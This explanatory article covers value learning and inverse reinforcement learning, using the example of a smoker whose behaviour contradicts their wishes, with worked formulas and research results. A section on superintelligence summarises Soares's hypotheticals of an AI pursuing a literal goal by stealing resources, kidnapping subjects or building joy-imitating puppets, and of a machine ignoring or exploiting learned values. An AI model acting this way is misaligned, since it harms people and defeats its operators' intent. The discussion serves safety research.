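# Inferring the values people intend from inconsistent behaviour, as a problem for a superintelligent learner

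## The problem and the concepts it uses

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that asks how a machine could find out what people want well enough to act on it. Most of the machine's evidence is behaviour, and people often behave in ways that do not match what they want. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. They point out that a model can predict well and still fail to identify what the person values. A machine that treated the daily smoking as strong evidence that this person values smoking might predict the next cigarette very accurately, but it would try to help by supplying more cigarettes.

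This smoker is fairly typical. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 28.8 million adults in the United States smoked in 2022, and 67.7% of them wanted to stop. About half had tried within the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded. In a 2014 survey, 71.5% of smokers regretted having started, according to *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017). But 17% of American adults who smoke do so every day and never plan to quit, according to *Predictors of cigarette discontinuation and reduction among adults never planning to quit*. So of two people who each smoke twenty cigarettes, one may want to stop and the other to continue.

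The pattern also appears outside the use of addictive drugs, for example in social media use. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of social media sessions that people later regret, treats the regret as the user's own judgement that a session conflicted with what they otherwise valued. It cites an analysis of more than 34,000 smartphone screenshots in which about 60% of sessions drifted from their original purpose.

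"What the person wants" can mean several things. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A smoker might give the instruction "buy me a pack" but have an interest in healthy lungs. Here the learner must infer the person's *intended values*, meaning what the person is trying to achieve or respect when acting, whether or not the action succeeds.

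### Five ways behaviour departs from values

Machine learning methods have usually assumed that people choose well apart from some random noise. Evans and colleagues object that real errors are more systematic and come from persistent false beliefs, poor planning and biases such as inconsistency over time. These three, together with random slips and wishes that really conflict, make five kinds of departure from choosing well to separate.

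A random slip has no pattern, as when the smoker means to buy nicotine gum but picks up the wrong packet. Slips tend to average out over many observations, so they are the easiest kind of error to handle. The popular "Boltzmann-rational" model, which assumes that people choose better options more often but not always, treats every error roughly as a random slip.

Inferring values is harder when people hold false beliefs. If the smoker cares about health but thinks that cigarettes labelled "light" do little harm, smoking them is sensible given that belief. *More Than Irrational* (2025) shows how a limited memory can produce such beliefs. Its simulated users forget part of what they have seen, misjudge their situation as a result, and then choose well given what they believe. People can also be wrong about their own tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi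 and colleagues, 2026) describes a film viewer who tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers. The early choices are experiments, so a recommendation system that reads them as preferences will misjudge the viewer's tastes.

A person with limited planning ability may know all the relevant facts and still not work out where a series of steps leads. The smoker accepts an invitation to a bar on Friday, knowing that everyone there smokes, but doesn't foresee that going will make smoking more likely.

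Some choices reverse over time. Evans and colleagues describe someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When day 30 arrives, this person takes the $100, despite having learned nothing new. Similarly, a smoker decides at breakfast to skip that night's cigarette, then lights it at nine in the evening.

Finally, a person's wishes may conflict. The smoker may care about living to see grandchildren and also about the ten minutes outside with colleagues that a cigarette makes possible. Neither wish is a mistake, so the machine has no error to correct for, and the smoker may not have a single set of intended values.

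Any of these could explain the same act of smoking, and the right help depends on which one does. Facts about light cigarettes don't help a person whose resolve fails at nine o'clock at night. That person might welcome a locked cupboard, but someone who has weighed the grandchildren against the colleagues and chosen to smoke would find it insulting.

### The formal vocabulary

Researchers describe these situations with a few terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. One evening in the smoker's life can illustrate them.

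On the way home the smoker passes a shop. A *state* is a situation the person can be in, such as "at the shop" or "at home with a pack". An *action* is something the person can do there. A *reward function* gives each state or action a number for how good it is, and serves as a formal stand-in for values. Here are two possible reward functions for the evening, with invented numbers:

| State | Action | Reward if the person wants to quit | Reward if the person is happy to smoke |
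|---|---|---|---|
| At the shop | Buy a pack | −1 | −1 |
| At the shop | Walk past | 0 | 0 |
| At home with a pack | Smoke | −3 | +3 |
| At home with a pack | Leave it | 0 | 0 |

A *policy* is a description of what someone would do in every situation, including situations that never come up. The smoker's policy is to buy cigarettes when at the shop and to smoke when at home with a pack.

*Regret*, in the technical sense, is the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one. If the person wants to quit, buying and smoking adds up to −4 while walking past gives 0, so the regret is 4. If the person is happy to smoke, the same policy gives +2, the best available that evening, so the regret is 0. Regret also measures the damage a helper can do. A machine that steers the happy smoker past the shop causes a regret of 2, and one that buys cigarettes for the person who wants to quit causes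 a regret of 4.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term *planner* for the process p that turns a person's reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all of the person's biases and limits. A flawless planner turns the "wants to quit" rewards into a policy of walking past the shop. A planner that gives in to any cigarette within reach turns those same rewards into "buy, smoke", which is also the policy a flawless planner produces from the "happy to smoke" rewards. The two smokers who buy and smoke have opposite values, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the difficulty of telling such cases apart by behaviour is general.

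The learner therefore has to work with probabilities. A *prior* is how likely each explanation is before the learner sees any behaviour, and a *posterior* is how likely it is afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(R, p | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, p) × P(R, p)

The posterior for a pair of values and planner is proportional to the pair's prior times the probability it gives the observed behaviour. Suppose the learner takes its prior from the survey of American smokers, so 68% for "wants to quit" and 32% for "happy to smoke". Real people are less regular than the policies above, so suppose also that the person who wants to quit manages to walk past the shop one evening in ten, and the happy smoker forgets to stop one evening in fifty. If the learner sees a purchase, the probability of "wants to quit" falls only from 68% to 66%. Seeing the smoker walk past is much more informative, and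 raises the probability from 68% to 91%.

However, that jump depends on the assumed rates. If happy smokers leave their wallets at work one evening in five, the same walk past the shop lowers the probability of "wants to quit" to about 52%. Changing only the learner's *error model*, its assumption about how people fall short of what they want, reverses the conclusion.

### Why copying is not enough

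A machine could copy what people do instead of inferring their values. Researchers call this imitation learning, and it avoids the questions about planners and error models. The alternative is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

Copying the smoker's behaviour is a problem because a machine that did so faithfully would buy the cigarettes. More generally, *What is ambitious value learning?* notes that imitation can at best match human performance, while a machine that knew what people care about could do better for them than they do for themselves.

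Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, studied what happens when people demonstrate a task to a robotic arm through a clumsy interface. With a joystick that controls only some directions at a time, even a skilled operator moves the arm in slow, separate segments. On a pick-and-place task, an arm that copied the demonstrations took 100 seconds. The researchers' own method scored situations by how close they were to the finished task, ignored which joystick movements had led there, and let the arm find its own route, which took 12 seconds. This is an easy case because the operators knew exactly what they wanted and achieved it, and only the joystick hindered them, so nobody had to decide which parts of their behaviour were mistakes about the goal.

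Copying people's behaviour also fails in situations where they have given no examples. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) justifies IRL on the grounds that a machine often has to work in an environment that behaves differently from the one where people gave their demonstrations, and that a reward function, unlike a list of actions, can carry over to the new environment. Economists have faced the same issue for decades. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has rarely changed it, so past behaviour shows little directly about what a lower tax would do. The economists inferred car owners' preferences and then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher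 tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

The Danish result shows how useful an inferred reward function can be, but it depends on the assumption that car owners choose rationally given their preferences, and the smoker is a counterexample to that kind of assumption.

### Why the question concerns a superintelligent learner

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives one of the standard statements of the problem, which is how people could build an intelligent machine that reliably learns what to value and acts as its operators intend. Nate Soares wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced it as the last of six reports on the institute's research agenda.

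Soares poses the question for a *superintelligent* system, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as one that far exceeds people in practically every kind of thinking. Suppose its programmers tell it to find a process that removes cancer cells without harming the patient. That instruction does not rule out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping test subjects. A human researcher would exclude those options without being told to. A superintelligent system is useful because it finds plans its programmers never imagined, which is also why they cannot check in advance that all of those plans are acceptable.

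More generally, when a system maximises one quantity, anything its goal leaves out tends to end up at an extreme value. Soares describes a machine whose goal is to produce as many expressions of human happiness as possible, as judged by a simple recogniser of faces and voices. The machine would score highest by making vast numbers of tiny puppets that imitate joy and take few resources to make. The goal sounds reasonable only because almost everything that has ever looked like a happy person has been one. If puppets were forbidden, the machine would turn to the next-best substitute for happy people.

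Weak systems already surprise their designers in this way. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The design used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The researchers had not excluded this possibility because they had not thought of it.

Soares concludes that writing values down by hand is difficult if not impossible, and compares the task to recognising cats in video. Nobody can write an exact rule for what a cat looks like, but people can train a system to find cats. Perhaps a system could learn values in the same indirect way, either from outcomes that people have labelled good or bad or from a model of the people themselves. Soares sees inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a possible start on the second approach, and warns that human preferences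 are "complex, multi-faceted, and often contradictory". Another worry is that the machine's concepts may come to differ from those of the people it serves.

None of this assumes that superintelligence is close. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) emphasizes superintelligence because more powerful minds have bigger effects on the world, and he says explicitly that this is not a forecast that superintelligence will come soon. Less capable systems raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think the problem becomes more pressing as AI assistants grow more personal and have to infer what users want in tasks they have not yet mastered.

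A machine that inferred people's values perfectly would not necessarily be safe, because it might not act on them. Soares compares such a machine to human beings, who understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. They see no reason to adopt the goal of the process that created them. Likewise, a machine could know the smoker's values perfectly and ignore them, or use them against the smoker, as a tobacco company could if it knew exactly who wanted to quit and timed its advertising accordingly.

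Building a machine that pursues the values it has learned is therefore a further problem. IRL and related methods deal mainly with learning what people value. This comes first in one respect, because a machine whose goal is to serve the smoker still has to find out whether to buy the cigarettes.

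## Treating inconsistency as random error

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner guesses a reward function, predicts how a person with those rewards would behave, and compares the prediction with what the person did. It then adjusts the rewards to bring the two closer, and repeats the process until no adjustment improves the match.

The prediction step needs an error model, which the earliest versions of the method hardly had. The control theorist Rudolf Kálmán posed a form of the problem in 1964, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave it its modern form in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which set the task of extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Suppose a café customer orders tea on eight mornings out of ten and coffee on the other two. A learner that assumes perfect choice has to conclude that the customer values the two drinks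 equally, because otherwise a perfect chooser would order the same one every time. *Utility Extraction*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues more generally that methods which assume consistent behaviour can extract only trivial answers from real people.

Nielsen and Jensen (2004) addressed this problem in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*. They assumed that the person has a "true" set of values and that inconsistent choices are random deviations from it. Under this assumption, the two coffees are errors by someone who prefers tea.

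### The Boltzmann-rational formula

The Boltzmann-rational model puts this idea into numbers. The probability that a person picks option a is

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(b))

where R(a) is the reward from option a and the sum runs over every available option b. The bottom of the fraction only makes the probabilities add up to one, so researchers often write P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a)).

The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person ignores the rewards and chooses at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best option. If tea is worth one unit more than coffee, a customer with β = 1 orders tea 73% of the time, and a customer with β = 5 orders it 99% of the time. Big mistakes are also rarer than small ones. If tea is worth three units more instead of one, the customer with β = 1 orders it 95% of the time.

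With two options, A and B, the formula turns around easily:

R(A) − R(B) = (1/β) × ln[P(A) / P(B)]

Take β = 1. The customer chose tea (A) on eight occasions and coffee (B) on two, a ratio of 4, so the estimated gap in value is ln 4, or about 1.39. The learner can reach the same number by guessing and correcting:

| Proposed gap | Predicted teas in 10 mornings | Observed teas | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
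| 0 | 5.0 | 8 | Raise the gap |
| 1 | 7.3 | 8 | Raise the gap |
| 2 | 8.8 | 8 | Lower the gap |
| 1.39 | 8.0 | 8 | Stop |

The estimate from ten mornings has a standard error of about 0.79, which is how much it would typically vary from one set of ten mornings to another, so the data do not quite rule out an indifferent customer. The estimated gap also depends on the choice of β. With β = 2, the same mornings give a gap of 0.69 and the same predictions, because choices like these determine only the product of β and the gap.

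### The smoker under the same formula

Suppose a smoker who wants to quit smokes on 90 of 100 days. The ratio of smoking days to smoke-free days is 9, so with β = 1 the estimated gap is ln 9, or about 2.20, in favour of smoking. The learner concludes that this person values smoking and treats the ten smoke-free days as errors, although those were the days the smoker succeeded.

Collecting more data makes this worse, because a habit that pushes the same way every day does not average out as random slips do. If the days are independent, the standard error for n days and a smoking rate p is 1/√(np(1 − p)), which is 0.33 after 100 days. If the smoker goes on in the same way and smokes on 900 of 1,000 days, the estimate is still 2.20, but its standard error falls to 0.11. The estimate is then about 21 standard errors from "no preference", up from about 7, and still has the wrong sign.

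Adjusting β won't fix it either. For any positive β, the formula has a person choose the better of two options more than half the time, so a learner using the formula infers that people want whatever they do most often. In the earlier table of rewards, the smoker who wanted to quit gave smoking −3 and leaving the pack alone 0. A Boltzmann-rational person with those values and β = 1 would smoke on about 5 days in 100.

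A learner that treats inconsistency as random error can quickly abandon even a correct prior. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applied Bayes' rule to IRL, so that the learner assigns a probability to each possible reward function instead of making a single best guess. If the learner starts with the survey figure of 68% for "wants to quit" and considers only the two sets of rewards in that table, −3 or +3 for smoking, then with β = 1 each cigarette is about 20 times as probable if the person is happy to smoke. The prior is correct and quite strong, but one cigarette cuts the probability of "wants to quit" from 68% to about 10%, and a second the next evening cuts it to about half a percent.

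### From single choices to whole journeys

Most interesting behaviour consists of many linked choices. A driver turns left at a junction because of where the road leads, so the learner has to judge the turn by the rewards that follow it. Ramachandran and Amir therefore applied the exponential formula at each step, replacing R(a) with the total future reward of each action.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in doing this one junction at a time. Suppose three routes from A to B are equally good, and two of them share their first turn. The step-by-step formula splits drivers evenly at each junction, so it predicts that 50% will take the third route and 25% will take each of the other two. If real drivers split evenly among the three, a learner using that formula would wrongly infer that they dislike the third route.

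Their alternative applies the formula to whole routes. It describes each route by features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and requires that the predicted routes have the same average features as the real ones. Many different patterns of driving would satisfy that requirement. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, because any other pattern would build in a preference for certain routes that the features do not support. The answer turns out to be an exponential formula again:

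P(route) ∝ exp(reward of the route)

Routes with equal rewards are now equally likely, so each of the three gets a third of the drivers.

To fit the model, the learner starts with a guess at the penalty for each feature. It works backwards from the destination to find how likely a driver is to take each turn, then forwards from the starting point to calculate how often drivers would use each road. If the predicted trips contain more left turns on average than the real ones, it raises the penalty for a left turn. It repeats this until the averages match. The tea table follows the same rule, with cups of tea in place of left turns.

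Ziebart and colleagues tried this on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The map had over 300,000 road segments, and the model used 22 features. On trips it had not seen, the model's most likely route matched 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% for a prediction based on travel time alone. It matched at least 90% of the route on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the travel-time prediction and about 50% for Ramachandran and Amir's step-by-step formula. These useful gains came from predicting professional drivers, who know the roads well.

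### The same model in economics

Economists had been working on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. The Danish car study uses a model of this kind. In 1987, more than a decade before Ng and Russell's paper, John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices to sequences of choices. In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust compare the two fields and find that both arrived at the same choice formula.

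Economists and maximum entropy IRL explain the exponential formula differently. In the economists' version, the person makes no mistakes. Each option has a value the researcher can model plus a hidden part that only the person sees, such as a headache or a friend's visit, and the person always takes the option with the highest total. The choices look random to the researcher, who can't see the hidden part. If the hidden parts follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities match the exponential formula exactly. Maximum entropy IRL can be read as describing a person who randomises on purpose and gets some extra reward for doing so. Rawat and Rust remark that it is not clear why anyone would care about randomising.

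Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with matching settings the two accounts give the same choice probabilities for the same rewards, so a learner cannot tell which is correct from any record of what people did. The smoker's ten smoke-free days could be slips, deliberate variety or days on which not smoking really was the better option, and the learner would calculate 2.20 in each case. All three readings exclude the possibility that smoking on the other ninety days was the mistake.

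The assumptions behind the formula are made largely for convenience. Rawat and Rust describe the Gumbel curve as restrictive but say it greatly reduces computation, because the formula then has an exact solution. They give a similar reason for the usual assumption that the hidden influences on one choice are unrelated to those on the next. That assumption fits cravings poorly, since a craving tends to come back the following evening. Rawat and Rust also point out that people are evidently not perfect optimisers, since software now beats every human at chess. They add that there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited reasoning ability.

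### A large success in Google Maps

The random-error assumption can still work very well. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) used IRL to learn which routes travellers prefer. Rawat and Rust still know of no larger published application of IRL to real behaviour. The road network had 200 million states, the training data covered 110 million trips, and the largest reward function had 360 million adjustable numbers, including one for every road segment.

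In the test, a suggested route counted as correct only if it matched the driven route exactly. Worldwide, the fastest route matched on 39% of car trips. Google's existing method, which added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, reached 43%. The learned rewards reached just under 50%, a relative improvement of 15.9% over the existing method. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the team could test only in a smaller set of cities, the improvement was 24.1%.

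Barnes and colleagues also compared several error models in nine test cities. With the same kind of reward function, a method that predicts only the best route matched 46.8% of car trips. Ramachandran and Amir's formula matched 49.9%, maximum entropy IRL 50.1% and the team's own method 50.3%. Their method assumes that drivers weigh up many possibilities for the next few turns and then plan to take the best route from there. Allowing for random error therefore raised accuracy by about three percentage points, and the form of the randomness made little difference.

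Route choice suits the method well. The learner has the whole trip, so it knows where each traveller was going, and the map shows the alternatives. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, notes that a new destination changes only the end point of the problem, so one set of road rewards serves every trip. A driver who misses a turn in Cairo also has no effect on a driver in Orlando, so most such slips should cancel out over 110 million trips.

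In Nottingham, for example, Google's data marked a road as private because it had a large gate, so the app sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly used the road without trouble. The learner gave that segment a large positive reward, and the app began to recommend it. A learned reward includes whatever is needed to explain people's behaviour, and in this case it corrected an error in the map rather than measuring any special fondness for the road.

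People also did some of the sorting before the learning started. Barnes and colleagues removed trips that contained loops, had poor GPS signals or were unusually long, and relied on specialists with at least five years' experience of cleaning route data. Most of those trips were probably errors or bad recordings, though someone might take an unusually long route to enjoy the scenery. The team also chose the amount of randomness, trying a few values of the "temperature" (1/β) instead of measuring how often drivers go wrong. They acknowledge that, even after careful cleaning, the system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers prefer.

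The exact-match test can't show how many. It measures agreement with what people did, which is a fair guide to what they wanted as long as most drivers choose sensible routes most of the time. If most commuters in a town stuck to a slow road out of habit, a system that recommended it would score well. A program that recommended a cigarette every day would likewise match the smoker on 90 days out of 100.

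## Modelling particular errors: temptation, false belief and inexperience

Temptation or a false belief about what cigarettes do can explain why a person who wants to stop smoking still smokes on 90 days out of 100, but random error can't. Evans and colleagues built both explanations into the learner's error model, so that the learner infers from the same behaviour what a person values and what mistakes they make.

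### Why a preference can reverse

They model temptation as *hyperbolic discounting*. A reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how strongly the person favours the present. With k = 1, this formula produces the reversal between $100 and $110. Today, the $100 is worth 100, while the $110 due tomorrow is worth 110/2, or 55. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the $100 is worth 100/31, or 3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or 3.44. The preference reverses because the extra day's wait halves the value of money available today but takes only about 3% off money due in a month.

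The usual alternative, exponential discounting, multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for each day of delay. At 0.9 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $99, slightly less than $100 now. If both payments are pushed back a month, the $110 is worth $4.20 and the $100 is worth $4.24, so the $100 is still worth more. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 1955 proof that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

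A person's behaviour also depends on whether they foresee the reversal. Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym where joining has a reward of −1, a workout has a reward of −16, and the benefit of the workout, worth 30, arrives one step later. With k = 1, joining and exercising looks worthwhile from home, because −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has joined, the workout is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A *naive* person doesn't foresee this, so they join and never exercise. A *sophisticated* person foresees it and never joins. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* person, who joins and exercises as planned. All three have the same rewards and discount them in the same way.

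### Two walkers and two donut shops

Evans and colleagues set their main example on a small street map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, which takes her past a donut shop, and she goes in. No steady preference explains this well, since someone who wanted a donut would have gone to the other donut shop, which was closer to where she started, and someone who wanted the cafe would have kept walking. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated. She takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop, and reaches the cafe.

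In the model, each place has one value on arrival and another a step later. Suppose a donut gives +6 at once and −4 afterwards, for a total of 2, and the cafe gives nothing at once and +12 afterwards. With k = 1 and some invented distances, the options look like this:

| Where the person is standing | Nearer donut shop | Donut shop on the way | Cafe, short route | Cafe, long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
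| At the start | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| At the door of the donut shop on the way | – | 4.0 | 3.0 | – |

Alice reads the top row and picks the short route to the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 4 to her and the cafe 3, so she goes in. Beth reads both rows before she leaves. She knows the short route would end in a donut, which is worth 0.7 to her now, so she picks the long route, which is worth 1.3. If there were no long route, she would go straight to the nearer donut shop.

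The formal difference between the two is very small. The expected value of taking action a in state s, at a delay of d steps, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

where U is the undiscounted value, s′ is the next state, a′ is what the person expects to do there, and E means the average over the possibilities. Alice expects her later self to choose as she would now, with the delay still running at d + 1. Beth expects her later self to choose with the delay reset to 0, which is how both of them do choose when the time comes. Both choose by the Boltzmann-rational formula, so either can also make random slips.

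### Inferring values and errors together

The learner runs this model in reverse. It considers a large set of possible people, each described by five things: what each place is worth to them, what they believe about which places are open, whether they discount (and if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated), their k, and how random their choices are. Within fixed ranges, every value starts out equally likely. For each combination, the learner calculates how probable the observed walk would be and applies Bayes' rule. The result is a *joint posterior*, which gives a probability to each whole combination of values, beliefs and biases. The two main explanations for Alice's walk are that her choices are very random or that she is naive. If she is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than a donut, since she set out for it, but not so much more that she would have walked past the shop.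 With the invented numbers, and ignoring random slips, the cafe must be worth between 7 and 16. Beth's detour narrows that to between 9 and 16; above 16, she could have trusted herself on the short route. These limits depend on k, so the learner has to estimate the strength of temptation together with the value of the cafe.

False beliefs add more possible explanations of the same behaviour. Suppose the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed. Perhaps she wanted noodles, found the door locked and settled for the cafe. Her walk is evidence that she likes noodles a lot if she thought the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

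In the most striking case, one person takes three walks, eating donuts twice and reaching the cafe once, by Beth's detour. A learner that only allows for random error infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as a slip. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that the person prefers the cafe. The detour is strong evidence because a donut lover has no reason to make it, whereas someone who prefers the cafe could easily give in to temptation twice. Still, 0.59 is not far above even odds, and it depends on the prior, rising if the learner starts out thinking that very random behaviour is unlikely.

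Even a learner with the right model of temptation may not find out what would be best for the person. Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment, several reward functions remain consistent with unlimited observation of a person who discounts hyperbolically, and these can disagree about the best policy for someone who discounts differently. In their gym example, suppose a second person gets +1 from owning a membership card, loses 1 by exercising and gains nothing from it afterwards. If both people are naive with k = 1, both find joining better than staying at home by exactly 1, and exercising worse than leaving by exactly 1. They therefore join, skip the workout and make random slips equally often. Without discounting, however, the first person would gain 13 by joining and exercising, while the second would do best to buy the card and go home, so a helper that made both of them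 exercise would be right about only one. The theorem covers behaviour in a single environment, and Skalse and Abate mention other work that reduces such ambiguity by combining several.

### Comparing the model with human judges

Alice is fictional, so nobody can check a model's answer against her true values. Evans and colleagues instead asked people to interpret the same walks, reasoning that people are practised at working out what others want in simple everyday situations.

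In the first experiment, 120 people in two groups saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. For Alice, the explanations were temptation by the donuts, a wish for variety, a preference for donuts, and the cafe being too far. Temptation scored highest for Alice, and avoiding temptation scored highest for Beth. Because of the earlier walks, the experiment mainly tested how people explain an exception to an apparent preference.

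The second experiment removed those hints. In it, 31 people explained Alice's walk in their own words, and another 40 explained Beth's. One person thought the walker hadn't known about the closer donut shop, and another thought the walker might like the second shop better. The researchers sorted the explanations into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". The model and the participants agreed on the top three categories for each walk, which is a fairly loose test when the fourth is "other". Both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. The model's ranking arises because temptation produces these walks only if the values fall in a narrow range, as in the example above.

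In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks with two donut meals. The model had assigned a 59% probability to a preference for the cafe, and 54% of the people chose the cafe, with a reported margin of 7 points either way. That range includes an even split, so the majority may be due to chance. If each person gave one yes-or-no answer, the usual formula would make the margin about twice as wide. The result is still evidence against the idea that people simply tally choices, because then nearly everyone would have said donuts.

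Agreement with human judges is also a weak standard for a machine that should eventually understand people better than they understand one another. If the judges share a mistaken theory of temptation, a model that copies it will score well. Evans and colleagues list an alternative standard and more realistic settings as priorities.

### People who are still learning what they like

Alice's tastes and weaknesses stay fixed while the learner watches her. The film viewer is still trying out genres, which makes their preferences harder to infer. In May 2026, Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out what a machine can infer in such cases if it sees a person's choices but not how much the person enjoyed them. They compared two models of a person who is learning.

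A *no-regret learner* may explore in any way, as long as the average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. For example, if total regret equals the square root of the number of choices, the average is 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000. A *Boltzmann learner* keeps a running estimate of how good each option is and chooses by applying the exponential formula to those estimates. The estimates get closer to the truth over time, but the learner never quite stops trying the less attractive options.

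The results depend on which learner the machine is watching and on what it is trying to get right. "Possible" here means that the machine's average error also shrinks towards zero:

| What the machine tries to get right | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Proved possible | Conjectured possible |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational person with the true values would pick each option | Proved impossible | Conjectured possible |
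| The value of every option | Proved impossible | Proved possible |

A machine can easily find the best option for a person who is a no-regret learner. It guesses that the person's last choice is worth 1 and every other option is worth 0. Its guesses improve as the person's choices do, and its total regret exceeds the person's by at most 1. In a problem with many states, it does this separately in each state.

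In the impossibility proof, the viewer picks a thriller every time. This viewer may like only thrillers or may like every genre equally, and has no regret in either case. Both preferences lead to the same choices for ever, so any guess about the other genres must be badly wrong for at least one of them. The error matters as soon as the service runs out of thrillers and has to recommend something else.

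If the viewer is a Boltzmann learner, the machine can estimate the viewer's values by counting choices. Suppose the viewer has watched 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 westerns. With β = 1, the machine takes the logarithm of each share and subtracts the average of the three, which gives estimated values of 0.83 for thrillers, 0.14 for comedies and −0.96 for westerns. The viewer's early experiments distort the shares, but their effect fades as the viewer's own estimates improve. The method requires a known β and recovers only how the options compare, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues fix the total value in advance. Their guarantee applies only once the viewer has tried every genre, and it is weak for genres the viewer rarely picks. The two conjectured bounds would cover every choice, including the first.

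An earlier paper, *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), showed that a person's early experiments can reveal the true values of all the options, under the stronger assumption that the machine is given the exact rule by which the person explores. This is compatible with the impossibility proof, which covers every no-regret learner, including one who only ever chooses the best option. But the more efficiently a person learns, the less they reveal about the other options. A good learner tries a poor option only about log T times in T choices, so the smallest achievable error in estimating that option's value shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log T). Going from a thousand choices to a million reduces it by only about 30%.

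Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to infer what the person currently believes about the options, since those beliefs drive the choices. If the viewer gave up on westerns after one bad film, the machine would infer a low opinion of westerns, which may be mistaken. Their method converts the probability of each choice into the gap the person sees between that option and their usual favourite. It works only while the person is still exploring, because someone who almost always picks the same thing behaves almost identically whether the gap is large or very large. It also needs good estimates of the choice probabilities. In one set of simulations with four options, the simulated person made at least 500 choices between belief updates, but few people would watch 500 films without changing their minds about any genre.

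Unlike the no-regret learner and the Boltzmann learner, real people may never come to do well by their own true tastes. *Preference Discovery*, an economic study with a theory and an experiment, points out that trying something new means giving up something familiar. In its theory, people never learn their taste for some goods, especially rare or expensive ones, and learning is less likely for those who are poor, impatient or averse to risk. Their choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on what they would like best. A machine that took a settled habit as proof of a well-informed preference would misjudge what these people want. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that even their Boltzmann learner ends up with perfect estimates of value, and they leave modelling people with limited reasoning to future work.

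### Only the errors on the list

Evans and colleagues soon added several more biases to this kind of model. Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* describes the companion paper, from autumn 2015, in which they did so. In one example, someone promises to comment on a friend's paper and then puts it off for a week. A learner that assumes good planning infers that the person cares little about helping. One that allows for naive discounting infers that the person cares somewhat more, because it can attribute part of the delay to procrastination.

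In another example, a hiker chooses a spectacular but slightly dangerous peak. The model assumes the hiker judges the danger by imagining a few possible outcomes. If the chance of disaster is 1% and the hiker imagines ten outcomes, there is about a 90% chance that none of them includes a disaster, so choosing the peak doesn't show that the hiker thinks the view is worth the risk. Two other additions to the model cover people who ignore anything beyond a short time horizon and people who undervalue information they could use later.

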